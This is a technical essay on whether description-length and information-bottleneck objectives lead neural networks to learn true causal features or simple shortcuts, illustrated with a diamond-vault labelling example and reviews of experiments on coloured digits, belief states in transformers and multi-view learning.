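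The error on toy English is more serious. The selected network gave zero probability to at least one symbol that the grammar allows, so it treats some grammatical sentences as impossible. Its test score was originally infinite, and the 2.0% gap appears only after Abudy and colleagues replaced zero probabilities with one in ten billion. They made the same correction to all the L1, L2 and unpenalised results for Dyck-1, Dyck-2 and toy English, so description length still did better than the alternatives there.

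These results don't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as the data grow. The search used 500 strings. With more strings, the 9 extra bits would grow proportionally, while the 163-bit saving would stay fixed. At any given sample size, though, the shortest description is the true rule only if every simplification of that rule adds more bits for errors than it removes from the rule's length. A rare construction is the easiest part of a grammar to drop, since few training strings depend on it. The same would apply to the thief's screen if labellers able to detect such a screen rarely encountered one.

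### Training with the penalty

Abudy and colleagues used a genetic search because gradient descent, the usual training method, needs an objective that changes smoothly with the weights, and description length changes in jumps. Changing a weight from 0.1 to 0.1001 barely affects the predictions, but it raises the weight's length in the fraction code from 13 bits to 51.

Abudy and colleagues ran gradient descent with the other objectives, starting from correct networks for the three simplest languages. Training moved away from the correct solution every time. On Dyck-1, the weights grew from 148 bits to about 5,000, and the test gap rose from 0.8% to 1.0% without a penalty, 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2. They suggest that when ordinary training generalises well, it may do so because gradient descent does not fully minimise its objective.

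Smooth versions of the penalty go back to 1993, when Hinton and Van Camp trained networks to minimise the encoding length of their weights along with their errors. Lan and colleagues suspect that this and later methods still allow small weights to carry a lot of information. This seems less of a problem when a method adds noise to the weights and penalises precision, because the noise blurs the extra digits.

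*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) develops the theory for transformers, the design behind current language models. It starts from Kolmogorov's shortest program, which is at most a constant longer than any other computable description. The paper proves that objectives with a similar guarantee exist for transformers as the models' resources grow, and it constructs a differentiable version that gradient descent can use. On an algorithmic task, this version favored a simple solution that generalised well, but standard training still didn't find that solution from a random start. Prequential coding avoids encoding the weights by adding up a learner's prediction errors as the data arrive. Yang and colleagues proved that the excess in this sum is an upper bound on the parameters' description length.

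### The rule that generated the labels

A grammar produced the strings in all these experiments, so the true rule was the grammar. "Dogs think that dogs sleep" is a correct sentence of toy English whether or not dogs sleep, and a network that recovers the grammar exactly contains no information about dogs. The consistency theorem likewise guarantees only recovery of the distribution that generated the data, which may or may not involve the fact we care about.

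When people write the labels, those people are part of the process that generates the labels. The labeller who enters the vault checks for the diamond and then, at random, writes the wrong answer one time in five. Given enough labels, a method that satisfies the theorem's conditions recovers both this rule and W. The labeller at the camera writes "safe" whenever the picture shows a diamond. That is the true rule for this labeller's labels, so more labels only make the method more likely to select it.

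The labeller's error rate may also depend on the input. If every candidate has a single error rate, none of them is then right, and the failure Grünwald and Langford describe can occur. Adding candidates that describe where the labeller goes wrong makes the theorem apply again, but the model it guarantees then covers the labeller as well as the vault. As under the bottleneck, that model has to represent the diamond if the labeller is merely less accurate on blurred pictures, but not if the screen fools the labeller every time.

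## How the amount of data decides between shortcuts and causal features

When the labeller enters the vault but makes random mistakes, the camera model gives the shorter total description at 500 labels, and the diamond model does at 5,000. The diamond model takes 200 more bits to describe but uses 0.187 fewer bits per label, so its total becomes shorter after about 1,070 labels (200/0.187). Marty and colleagues apply the same calculation to shortcuts and causal features, and conclude that more data can make a learner drop a simple shortcut, but that even more data can make it adopt a complicated one.

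### Deriving the crossover

Suppose a learner has N examples from a mixture of training environments, and a candidate model p takes L(p) bits to describe. The expected length of the two-part message is

L(p) + N · E[−log₂ p(y|x)].

On average, each label takes H(Y|X) bits plus D(p) excess bits, where D(p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true label probabilities to the model's. Since H(Y|X) is the same for every candidate, the best model is the one that minimises

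L(p) + N · D(p).

This is N times the sum in Barron and Cover's index of resolvability, and for each candidate it is a straight line in N. If model A is shorter and model B is more accurate, their lines cross at

N* = [L(B) − L(A)] / [D(A) − D(B)].

The objective favors A when there are fewer than N* examples and B when there are more. If B is longer and no more accurate, the objective favors A however much data there is. This happens with the labeller at the camera, because the camera model is both shorter and better at predicting that labeller's answers.

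If that labeller notices the thief's screen one time in ten, a model that distinguishes the screen from the real diamond saves 0.041 bits per label. If this ability takes 200 bits to describe, the switch to this model comes at about 4,900 labels. If the thief used the screen in 1% of all cases instead of 25%, with visible thefts making up the difference, the model would save 0.0057 bits per label and the switch would come at about 35,000 labels.

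### Too little data and too much

Marty and colleagues compare three models. The shortcut model uses a simple cue, such as the water behind a bird. The causal model uses the bird's anatomy. The third model identifies the environment an image came from and uses the correlations that hold there. For example, it might recognise a particular park by its trees and use what it has learned about that park's birds.

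The lengths and excess bits in this table are invented:

| Model | Description (bits) | Excess bits per example | Total for 10,000 examples | Total for 100,000 | Total for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.10 | 1,100 | 10,100 | 100,100 |
| Causal | 2,000 | 0.02 | 2,200 | 4,000 | 22,000 |
| Infers the environment | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Above 1,900/0.08 = 23,750 examples, the causal model gives a shorter description than the shortcut. Above 8,000/0.02 = 400,000 examples, the model that infers the environment gives a shorter description than the causal model. The causal model therefore gives the shortest description only between these two dataset sizes.

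Below 23,750 examples, the extra bits the shortcut needs to encode the labels total less than the extra length of the causal model. This threshold is lower when the shortcut is less reliable. If the shortcut needed 0.20 extra bits per label instead of 0.10, the causal model would be preferred from about 10,600 examples. Marty and colleagues suggest more diverse training environments as one way to make the shortcut less reliable.

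The upper edge exists because the causal model also uses slightly more bits than necessary to encode each label. Clues to the environment carry information about the label that the anatomy doesn't provide, and beyond 400,000 examples the bits this saves justify 8,000 bits of description. The resulting model is the best predictor for the same mixture of environments, but it can fail in a new one. If the causal features are fully informative, in Ahuja and colleagues' sense, the causal model uses no excess bits and there is no upper edge.

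The causal model may also never win, whatever the amount of data. With these numbers, if the causal model took more than 8,020 bits to describe, the shortcut would win up to 99,000 examples and the model that infers the environment would win beyond that.

Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the data could keep a learner below the upper edge. This would be hard to do deliberately, because a developer would need to know roughly where the edge lies, and therefore which cues are unreliable. They also suggest that pretraining makes complex solutions available with less data, since a pretrained network already has much of the structure it needs. But this could apply to unreliable cues as well as causal ones. If pretraining halved all three lengths in the table, both edges would halve, to 11,875 and 200,000.

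### Estimating length from the speed of learning

Applying the formula to a neural network requires the network's description length, which Marty and colleagues estimate with prequential coding. A sender and a receiver both have the inputs and the same learning algorithm. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained network's probabilities. Both then train on that label, and the sender encodes the next one using the updated network. After the last label, the receiver can train an identical final network without the sender having transmitted any weights.

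The message is longer than it would have been if both had started with the final network, p_N. The difference is the estimate of that network's length:

L(p_N) ≈ Σᵢ [−log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ|xᵢ) + log₂ p_N(yᵢ|xᵢ)],

where pᵢ is the network that encodes label i. Suppose the first 200 labels take 1 bit each, the next 400 take 0.5 bits, and all later ones take 0.1. The estimate is 200 × 0.9 + 400 × 0.4 = 340 bits. A feature is simple by this measure if the network needs few examples to learn it. Retraining after every label would take too long, so Marty and colleagues retrain only at exponentially increasing dataset sizes and use each network to encode the whole of the next block.

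*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) calls this subtraction a non-rigorous heuristic because it doesn't provide a way to send the network in that number of bits. In the paper's method, a student network generates possible training examples and a teacher network selects among them. The sender transmits only the selections, which take few bits when the two networks nearly agree. The resulting codes are often orders of magnitude shorter than prequential ones. If Marty and colleagues' lengths were all ten times too large, their predicted crossovers would also be ten times too large.

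Yang and colleagues proved an upper bound that gives the subtraction a firmer basis, but the bound holds only on average and only for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. A network that relies on a cue that is right 75% of the time doesn't fit its labels that well unless it also memorises the exceptions.

The estimate also depends on which examples one uses to measure the final network's loss. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use new examples and find that random labels then add almost nothing to the estimate. A random yes-or-no label takes about 1 bit to encode before training, and a new one still takes about 1 bit afterwards. If they had used the training labels, a network that had memorised them would have almost no loss, and the estimate would be about 1 bit per label. Marty and colleagues describe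 their estimate in terms of unseen data, so it should measure the general rule and leave out most of what the network has memorised.

### Digits with colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the predicted crossovers on a variant of the coloured digits. The task is to say whether a handwritten digit is 5 or more. Each image comes from one of two environments. In one, digits labelled "5 or more" are red and the others are green, while in the other the colours are reversed. Colour alone therefore predicts the label only if one environment is more common.

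Some images also have a watermark, a column of 32 pixels along the right edge. Each environment has its own set of random patterns, so the watermark reveals the environment and hence what the colour means. A network has to memorise the patterns to use the watermark. Using more patterns makes this cue more complex but no less reliable.

A test of the lower edge used correctly labelled images without watermarks, 75% of which came from the same environment. A model that uses only colour is right 75% of the time and has an excess of 0.811 bits per label, while a model that reads the digit perfectly has no excess.

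The other test concerned the upper edge. The environments were equally common, each had 50 watermark patterns, and a random 15% of the labels were wrong. The digit predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, with an excess of 0.610 bits. But the colour depends on the label after any mistake, so colour and watermark together predict every label, including the wrong ones. Although Marty and colleagues flipped the labels at random, the errors are systematic in the sense that the input reveals them.

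Once a network uses colour and watermark in this way, the digit's shape adds nothing to the prediction, and the minimal sufficient representation is T = Y. If W is whether the digit is really 5 or more, this T contains only 0.39 bits of information about W, compared with the full bit for a T that recorded the answer from the digit's shape.

To estimate the model lengths, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which they had shuffled every cue except the one of interest. They also included networks at earlier stages of learning, such as one that recognises only rough digit shapes, as shorter but less accurate candidates. The predicted transition is the dataset size at which a different cue begins to give the shortest total length.

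They then trained new networks on the original data at many dataset sizes. To measure how much a network relied on a cue, they shuffled that cue among the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The observed transition is the dataset size at which shuffling one cue begins to lower accuracy more than shuffling the other.

With more data, the networks in the lower-edge test shifted from colour to digit shape. In the upper-edge test, the networks relied most on digit shape at intermediate dataset sizes, then shifted to the watermark at larger ones. The transitions occurred near the predicted sizes but were gradual, while the formula gives an abrupt switch.

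Marty and colleagues also varied the cues. When colour was a weaker predictor, the networks switched to digit shape sooner. Adding label errors made them stop using digit shape sooner, and adding watermark patterns made them stop later. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed transitions correlated at 0.976, and most were nearly equal.

This is strong evidence that description length, estimated in this way, predicts which cue these networks use. But the estimate comes from how quickly the same kind of network learns each cue alone, so the experiment shows only that learning speeds for separate cues predict the choice between them. A measure of simplicity independent of the network might not predict the choice as well.

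Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their candidate models use completely separate features. Near a transition, a real network can combine two cues. Most real tasks also have many partly predictive cues that are hard to separate. The images are semi-synthetic, and the networks have only two hidden layers of 256 units because prequential coding requires training many networks from scratch.

### Earlier evidence on simple cues

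In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) estimated how simple a cue is by the size of network it requires. They trained networks on images of simple shapes in which colour, scale, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on images where the cues disagreed. Three kinds of network all followed colour most closely.

They also looked for the smallest version of one network that could learn each cue with under 1% training error. Colour required 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while orientation was not fully learnable even with 273,000. Parameter count is only a rough proxy for description length, but this order largely matched the order in which the networks favoured the cues. The crossover formula also favours the simplest cue, however much data there is, because cues that are all perfectly predictive have the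 same excess bits.

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) varied the reliability of the shortcut instead of the number of examples. They fine-tuned pretrained language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. In one dataset, the correct rule was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was that grammatical sentences began with certain words, such as "often". They made the shortcut less reliable by replacing up to 50% of the examples with ungrammatical sentences that also began with those words.

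Lovering and colleagues used prequential coding to measure how hard each feature was to extract. Across 20 pairs of features, the easier the correct rule was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed before they followed it. The rank correlation was −0.82 for the language model BERT and −0.67 for T5, another language model. In the formula, counterexamples raise the shortcut's excess bits, and a smaller increase is enough when the difference in length is smaller. When the correct rule was the easier one, the models learned it even without counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not establish a causal link between how easy a feature is to extract and whether a model uses it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar tendency when models learn from rewards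 instead of labels.

### Transformers and larger models

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports a transition in small transformers that resembles the upper edge. In one of the paper's tasks, each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, and the network predicts the next ball. It can memorise the contents of those urns or learn a general rule for estimating any urn's contents from the balls drawn so far. Memorising gives better predictions on the training urns but fails on new ones. With a moderate number of urns, the transformers first behaved as if they had learned the general rule and later as if they had memorised the urns.

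Their formula for the time of this switch is

N* = [ΔK^β / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the difference in average loss, and ΔK^β is the difference in complexity after raising each solution's complexity to the power β. With α = 0 and β = 1, the formula is the ratio from Marty and colleagues' analysis, apart from a constant. A positive α makes the switch later because evidence accumulates more slowly as training continues. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each solution with ordinary compression software, so this measure, unlike prequential coding, doesn't depend on the network. But they fit α, β and γ to the transformers' behaviour. The fitted model matched the transformers' predictions with an average R² of 0.97 on a regression task, where 1 is a perfect match.

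The fitted value of β fell as the networks got wider, so wider networks penalised complexity less and memorised more. Qiu and colleagues also found that, at equal loss, larger models have shorter codes. If the same holds for the cues that Marty and colleagues studied, larger networks should need less data to abandon simple shortcuts, but also less data to adopt complicated, unreliable cues.

The formula assumes that training finds the shortest description, which may not be true. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers and simpler networks on strings of bits. Each feature was whether a hidden subset of the bits contained an odd number of 1s, so longer strings made the feature harder to learn. When two features differed in difficulty and reliability, both kinds of network used the better one in every case with 80,000 or more examples, as the lower edge would suggest.

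With a single 18-bit feature and a fixed 10,000 training steps, however, more data lowered the transformers' test accuracy, from 76% with 8,000 examples to 50%, or chance, with 80,000. Training accuracy on the larger set was only 51%, so the transformers had run out of training time rather than overfitted. With ten times as many steps, they reached 100%. In another test, Paren combined five easy features, each right 60% of the time, with a hard feature that was always right. When the hard feature was complex enough, the transformers failed to learn it even with an unlimited supply of new examples and 100,000 steps, although an ideal compressor would have adopted it.

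Evidence from much larger models is less direct. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares Tülu 3 language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same examples. All three picked up accidental patterns in those examples, such as shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model did so most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. Because the fine-tuning data didn't vary, the comparison doesn't show whether more examples would have kept the models from learning these patterns.

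## When the target is another observation of the world

An objective doesn't need a labeller if Y is another observation, such as the next reading from the same instrument or a second photograph of the same scene. Developers don't have to know the right answer, so nobody's mistaken judgement enters Y. The optimal T keeps what the input reveals about the other observation, which includes information about W only to the extent that W affects what the instruments show.

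### Grouping histories by their futures

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, study the case in which X is a process's entire history and Y is its entire future. They put two histories in the same "causal state" if both give the same probability to every possible future. The causal state is again the minimal sufficient representation, with futures in place of labels. They prove that it predicts the future as well as the entire history does, and that no grouping that predicts equally well has lower entropy. Any grouping that matches it in both prediction and entropy is the same grouping, apart from histories with probability zero.

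Compression can then recover a fact that nobody has labelled. Suppose the vault camera takes one picture a day, and the thief's screen has a 10% chance of failing each day, after which the pictures show an empty stand. The first time a picture shows a diamond, the diamond is fake with probability 1/3. That probability falls to 15% if the next ten pictures also show a diamond, and to 2% if the next thirty do. If there are no further thefts, only a fake diamond can disappear, so this probability affects the forecast for every later day, and an optimal T has to record it.

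T then holds the probability that there is a screen, because the history doesn't determine whether there is one. If screens never failed, the real diamond and the picture of it would be followed by the same observations, and T would merge them, as it did with the labeller at the camera. Causal states recover hidden facts only as far as later observations can distinguish them.

The result also requires Y to be the whole future. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that if Y is only the next few observations, a coarser grouping can predict them just as well with less information. For example, if every screen failed on its thirtieth day, a model that predicted only tomorrow's picture could treat the screen and the diamond alike for the first four weeks.

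They use "causal" in what they call an extremely weak sense, meaning that one kind of event regularly follows another. A falling barometer can help define a causal state because storms tend to follow, although holding the needle still would not prevent a storm. Their proofs assume we know the exact probability of every sequence and that these probabilities don't change over time. The second assumption doesn't hold for the vault, but Armstrong's averaging argument leads to the same grouping without it.

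### Belief states in small transformers

Researchers have looked for such states in neural networks by generating the training data from a hidden Markov model. This is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who knows the model but sees only the symbols can keep a belief state, which lists the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. When a new symbol x arrives, Bayes' rule updates the belief b to

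b′ = b Mₓ / (sum of the entries of b Mₓ),

where entry (i, j) of the matrix Mₓ is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. If the model has no redundant hidden states, two histories have the same future exactly when they lead to the same belief.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol of such processes. They fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the correct belief state. In a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the linear map recovered this fractal from the activations. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and fitted the map again, the pattern collapsed to a point.

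Their second process shows why a network might keep more than it needs for the next symbol. The process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help to predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. Different belief states can therefore give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

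According to theory, a recurrent network, which carries a summary forward from step to step, must keep this information to predict optimally. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols, so the theory applies less directly, and Shai and colleagues treat the result as an empirical finding. In the second process, they could read the beliefs only by combining activations from all layers. Someone had also hand-built a transformer that solves this task without representing the beliefs linearly.

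These networks had no compression penalty, and a good linear fit shows only that T contains the beliefs, not that it contains little else. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing compression. Each token in its data combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 242 dimensions, but tracking the five processes separately takes only 10 and loses no information. The transformers ended up using about 11 dimensions, even when they had room for all 242.

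They then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so the beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and tracking them separately loses predictive information. The networks still compressed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. Under heavier noise, the networks expanded later and recovered some of the lost information. This sequence resembles the move from simple to complex cues as the amount of data grows, although the number of dimensions doesn't measure bits. A network that stops training early may therefore represent the hidden states less accurately because its representation is smaller. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the separate-beliefs result to two agents that respond to each other, and finds that the belief about each is represented separately.

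### Belief states in language models

The processes in the 2024 experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six openly available language models. They gave each one 40 prompts, each with 20,000 letters generated by a different hidden Markov model that was probably absent from the training data. A linear map recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the process.

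They also changed the activations to encode a different belief. The models' predictions shifted towards those the new belief implied, while inserting random beliefs had no such effect. The models therefore rely on the part of the activations that the probe found.

The high R² values exaggerate how much the models track. For most processes, sequences with no long-range structure also gave surprisingly high scores. The predictions of the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters, even though its activations held more information than that. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the part of the belief that doesn't affect the next letter influences later predictions. They also chose processes that the models could predict well.

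Tracking is much weaker when the hidden variable is only one of many influences on a text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary prose and, at each token, added one of eight unrelated feature directions to its internal activations. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one usually stayed the same from one token to the next and otherwise moved to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on the resulting text alone.

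An ideal observer who knows the writer's probabilities can identify the active direction 76% of the time. A linear map from the student's activations was correct 58% of the time and recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. For another student, trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, the R² on the same documents was 0.41. Most of the R² therefore came from recognising each direction's effect on the text, and only 0.08 from learning how the directions follow one another. The hidden variable contributed 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token, so a network with limited capacity would have gained little from tracking it precisely.

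In all these experiments, the hidden state belongs to the process that produces the symbols. When that process is a person writing, the hidden state includes the writer's beliefs, which may differ from W.

### Two views of the same scene

The second observation can also come from the same moment. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, take two views of the same thing, V₁ and V₂, and compute T from V₁. They minimise

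I(V₁;T|V₂) − λ I(V₂;T).

The first term is the information T holds about V₁ that V₂ does not share, and the second rewards information that both share. Since T depends on V₂ only through V₁, I(V₁;T) is the sum of I(V₁;T|V₂) and I(V₂;T). The objective therefore equals

I(V₁;T) − (1 + λ) I(V₂;T),

which is the ordinary bottleneck with the second view as Y and β = 1 + λ. In practice, Federici and colleagues train an encoder for each view. They reward the information that the two representations share and penalise differences between the distributions the two encoders produce.

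Suppose the first view of the vault consists of a camera picture and the reading of a scale under the stand. Together these distinguish the real diamond, the visible theft and the theft behind a screen. What the minimal sufficient T keeps depends on the second view:

| Second view | What T keeps | Bits about the first view | Bits about the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| A camera that the same screen fools | The picture | 0.811 | 0.311 |
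| A camera behind the screen, wrong 20% of the time at random | Whether the diamond is there | 1 | 1 |
| An exact copy of the first view | All three situations | 1.5 | 1 |

T leaves out the random errors of the camera behind the screen, just as it left out those of the labeller who goes into the vault. It would also leave out dirt on the first camera's lens, because the dirt doesn't affect the other camera's image. The same applies to any errors and details that appear in only one view.

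With two cameras in front of the screen, both views contain the same error, and T keeps it. T also drops the scale reading, because once the first picture shows a diamond, the weight on the stand doesn't help to predict the second picture. The first view contained all the evidence needed to detect the theft, but the objective removed the part that the second view lacked. Agreement between views is evidence of truth only if they can't make the same error, and this objective discards a fact that only one instrument detects just as it discards that instrument's noise.

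Federici and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. They call the views mutually redundant for a question if neither adds anything to the answer once we have the other. A T that keeps everything the views share is then as useful for that question as both views together. The scale violates this condition, since it adds 0.689 bits about the diamond to what the second camera shows. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The unreliable camera behind the screen also violates it, because the first view settles a question that this camera does not, yet T still keeps W.

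When there is only one view, these methods create two by altering the input at random, for example by shifting a photograph slightly. T then discards fine detail about position. This is harmless for identifying an object, but not for detecting whether someone has moved the diamond by a centimetre. Choosing the alterations requires a judgement about which differences don't matter, so some supervision remains even without labels.

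### Keeping enough state to act

A system that chooses actions needs facts that a passive forecast can leave out. Suppose a button switches the vault door between locked and unlocked, and in the training data a guard presses it at random half the time. The guard's task is to keep the door locked whenever the diamond is inside, so T has to include both the lock and the diamond. Assume the camera shows both correctly.

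If the objective is to predict future observations from the present one alone, T discards the state of the lock. The guard presses the button at random half the time, so the door is equally likely to be locked a moment later whatever its state now. If the predictor also receives the guard's action, the lock's present state determines its next one, and T has to keep it. T also keeps whether the diamond is present, because that predicts whether it will be present later.

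A third objective infers the guard's action from two successive observations. T must then record the lock, because a change in it reveals that the guard pressed the button. But the diamond doesn't help identify the action, so an optimal T leaves it out. All three objectives concern what happens over time, but only predicting the next observation from the present one and the action makes T record both the lock and the diamond. Even with that objective, T would not record a screen that never failed.

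*DRIBO* (2021) applies the two-view bottleneck to agents that learn by trial and error. Its representation is conditioned on the previous action, and its two views are randomly altered versions of the same observation. The argument that T contains enough information for the task again rests on the assumption that both views show everything the task requires.

### Do predictive objectives track the surroundings instead?

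Liu (2026) argues in *The Predictive-Causal Gap* that predictive training has a more basic problem. A model that observes a system together with its surroundings may represent the surroundings because they are easier to predict, and Liu argues that neither greater capacity nor an information bottleneck corrects this. Part of the argument holds, but the main example and several of the experiments don't support it.

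In the example, s is the system and e is its surroundings. They change according to

s(t+1) = 0.05 s(t) − 0.90 e(t) + noise of variance 0.05,

e(t+1) = 0.98 e(t) + noise of variance 0.10.

The surroundings change slowly and strongly affect the system, while the system hardly affects its own next value. The encoder has to summarise both in one number, T = s cos θ + e sin θ, so θ = 0° encodes only the system and 90° only the surroundings. The objective is to predict the next value of T from the current one with the smallest squared error. That error is

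R = Var(T) (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between successive values of T.

Liu's theorem states that there are stable dynamics for which every encoder that minimises R gives more weight to the surroundings than to the system. The proof uses the example above, where the minimum is at 43.7°. Recomputing the variances gives:

| Encoder | Variance of T | Share of variance predicted | Error, R |
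|---|---|---|---|
| System only (0°) | 2.312 | 92.5% | 0.174 |
| Surroundings only (90°) | 2.525 | 96.0% | 0.100 |
| Liu's minimum (43.7°) | 0.0742 | 0.2% | 0.0740 |

At 43.7°, the weight is 0.72 on the system and 0.69 on the surroundings, so the example doesn't satisfy the theorem it is meant to prove. The formal version in the supplement is only that the best encoder isn't the system alone, which is correct.

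The best encoder also predicts almost nothing. Since s and e have a correlation of −0.97, adding them in nearly equal amounts cancels most of both and leaves a small remainder that is mostly new noise. The error is low because T barely varies. The remainder has a correlation of only about 0.13 with the system and 0.12 with the surroundings, so the encoder has discarded most of the information about both, rather than keeping the surroundings and discarding the system.

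*SJEPA* (Huang, 2026) describes the same weakness in a method that learns a representation together with simple equations for how it changes. The encoder can make the equations trivial by making the representation nearly constant. Huang produced this collapse in an experiment without safeguards, and prevents it by requiring the representation to vary. Liu fixes the length of the weight vector, which rules out a constant T but not one in which the variables cancel.

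The theorem's stronger statement is still true, and a simpler example proves it. R can't be lower than the new noise that enters T at each step. If the two variables don't affect each other and the surroundings have less noise, the best encoder is the surroundings alone. But this shows that R favors variables with less new noise rather than slower ones. Removing the coupling from Liu's example leaves an error of 0.05 for the system and 0.10 for the surroundings, so the system is the better encoder, even though we can predict only 0.25% of its variance, compared with 96% for the surroundings.

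Liu also compared encoders across 160 settings, and encoding the system alone was best only in the 40 without coupling. This test counts any departure from 0° as a failure, so it doesn't show how often the surroundings dominate.

### The bottleneck in Liu's example

To test a bottleneck, Liu adds β log Var(T) to R. The penalty is smallest at 43.7°, almost exactly where R is smallest, and Liu concludes that compression reinforces the bias towards the surroundings. But this encoder has no noise, so reducing the variance of T doesn't limit the information T carries. The two terms are smallest at nearly the same angle because both are low when T hardly varies.

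An actual information bottleneck, with the present values of s and e as the input and their next values as Y, gives a different answer. For Gaussian variables, T starts to record a combination of s and e when β exceeds 1/ρ², where ρ² is the share of that combination's variance that the next values explain. The first combination T records weights the surroundings by 1.00 and the system by 0.04, with opposite signs. Its ρ² is 0.986, so T records it when β is just above 1. The second has a ρ² of 0.0024, so T records it only when β is above about 410.

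Liu's conclusion about the bottleneck is therefore closer to the truth than the argument for it. At any ordinary β, T would be almost a copy of the surroundings. Other reasonable objectives also favor the surroundings. The combination that best predicts its own next value, as a share of its variance, weights the surroundings at 0.88 and the system at 0.48. If T has to predict the next values of both variables with the smallest total squared error, the weights are 1.00 and 0.03. A predictive objective does favor slow, predictable variables once it can no longer succeed by shrinking T.

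This preference is less damaging here than it sounds. The surroundings account for 94% of the system's variance, so a T that copies e still provides about 2 bits about s. It omits the system's own recent noise, which hardly affects what happens next. Calling s the causal choice is also odd, since e has a much larger effect than s on the system's next value. In Liu's own calculation, e predicts the next s with an error of 0.050, compared with 0.174 for the current s.

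The loss would be serious if W were a fast or isolated variable. For example, suppose the state of the diamond affected few later pictures while daylight changed all of them. A bottleneck trained to predict the camera's next picture could then represent the daylight at a much lower β than it would need to represent the diamond.

### What Liu's networks learned

Liu also trained small neural encoders on 539 versions of the two-variable problem, with five runs each. The paper measures "causal fidelity", the share of an encoder's sensitivity that is to small changes in the system rather than the surroundings. The mean was 0.49, so on average the encoders were about equally sensitive to both. Only 2.5% of the runs scored above 0.70, strongly favoring the system, and 0.6% scored below 0.30, strongly favoring the surroundings.

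The networks' error was 99.3% lower than the best linear encoder's, which Liu takes as evidence that the networks learned a much more predictive representation. But the linear encoders had weights of fixed length, and Liu states no such limit for the networks. A network could achieve the same reduction by making its output about twelve times smaller.

With 10 to 100 surrounding variables, Liu reports a fidelity of almost exactly zero and calls the encoder causally blind. The set-up in the paper can't produce these numbers. For 10 variables, the error of the system-only encoder exceeds the minimum by 0.60 on average, but the system's total variance is at most about 0.49, and the best prediction can't have an error larger than the variance. In the settings with the weakest coupling, the system's variance is at most 0.055, while any encoder that ignores the system has an error of at least 0.10.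 An encoder that used only the system would do better there, so the best encoder can't ignore it.

The last experiment used recurrent networks and a nonlinear oscillator driven by slowly changing surroundings. The hidden units correlated more strongly with the surroundings than with the oscillator in 55% of the networks trained to predict both, compared with 24% of those trained to predict only the oscillator. But the differences in correlation were tiny. When Liu required the correlation with the surroundings to be at least 5% stronger, only 1 of the 51 networks trained to predict both qualified, and none of the other 49 did. Liu acknowledges the weak signal and relies more on a test in which the surroundings changed.

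In that test, Liu tripled the rate at which the surroundings return to their average and doubled the size of their random fluctuations. The first group's median error rose by a factor of 1.82, while the second group's stayed the same. The new noise alone could explain this. Its combined variance for both variables rises from 0.13 to 0.25 in the model's units, a factor of 1.92, while the system's own noise doesn't change. If Liu scored each network on everything it predicted, even a perfect predictor would show nearly the same difference between the groups. A fairer comparison would score both groups only on their predictions of the system.

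## Language models trained on contradictory text

A language model's supervision signal also consists of observations, in this case of what people wrote. When writers disagree about a fact, the same question precedes different answers in the training text, and at most one of them is right. For compression to favor truth, the objective must therefore favor the right answer even when the wrong one is just as common.

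### Next-token prediction as compression

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. With exact arithmetic, the code for a document is only a bit or two longer than the ideal length, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gave the text. The usual training loss is this ideal length averaged over tokens, apart from the choice of units. Language models therefore already train on a maximum-compression objective, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), Schmidhuber and Heil compressed text with a small neural network as early as 1996.

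This loss is only the second half of the description-length sum, the length of the data given the model. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which ranks language models by how well they compress documents, likewise leaves out the bits needed to store the parameters. A penalty on the model's length can still enter indirectly. If every text is new when the model reaches it, the losses during training add up to the length of a prequential code, in which a pattern that takes many examples to learn adds many bits. But *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* notes that the theory linking prediction and compression does not yet give guarantees for real large language models.

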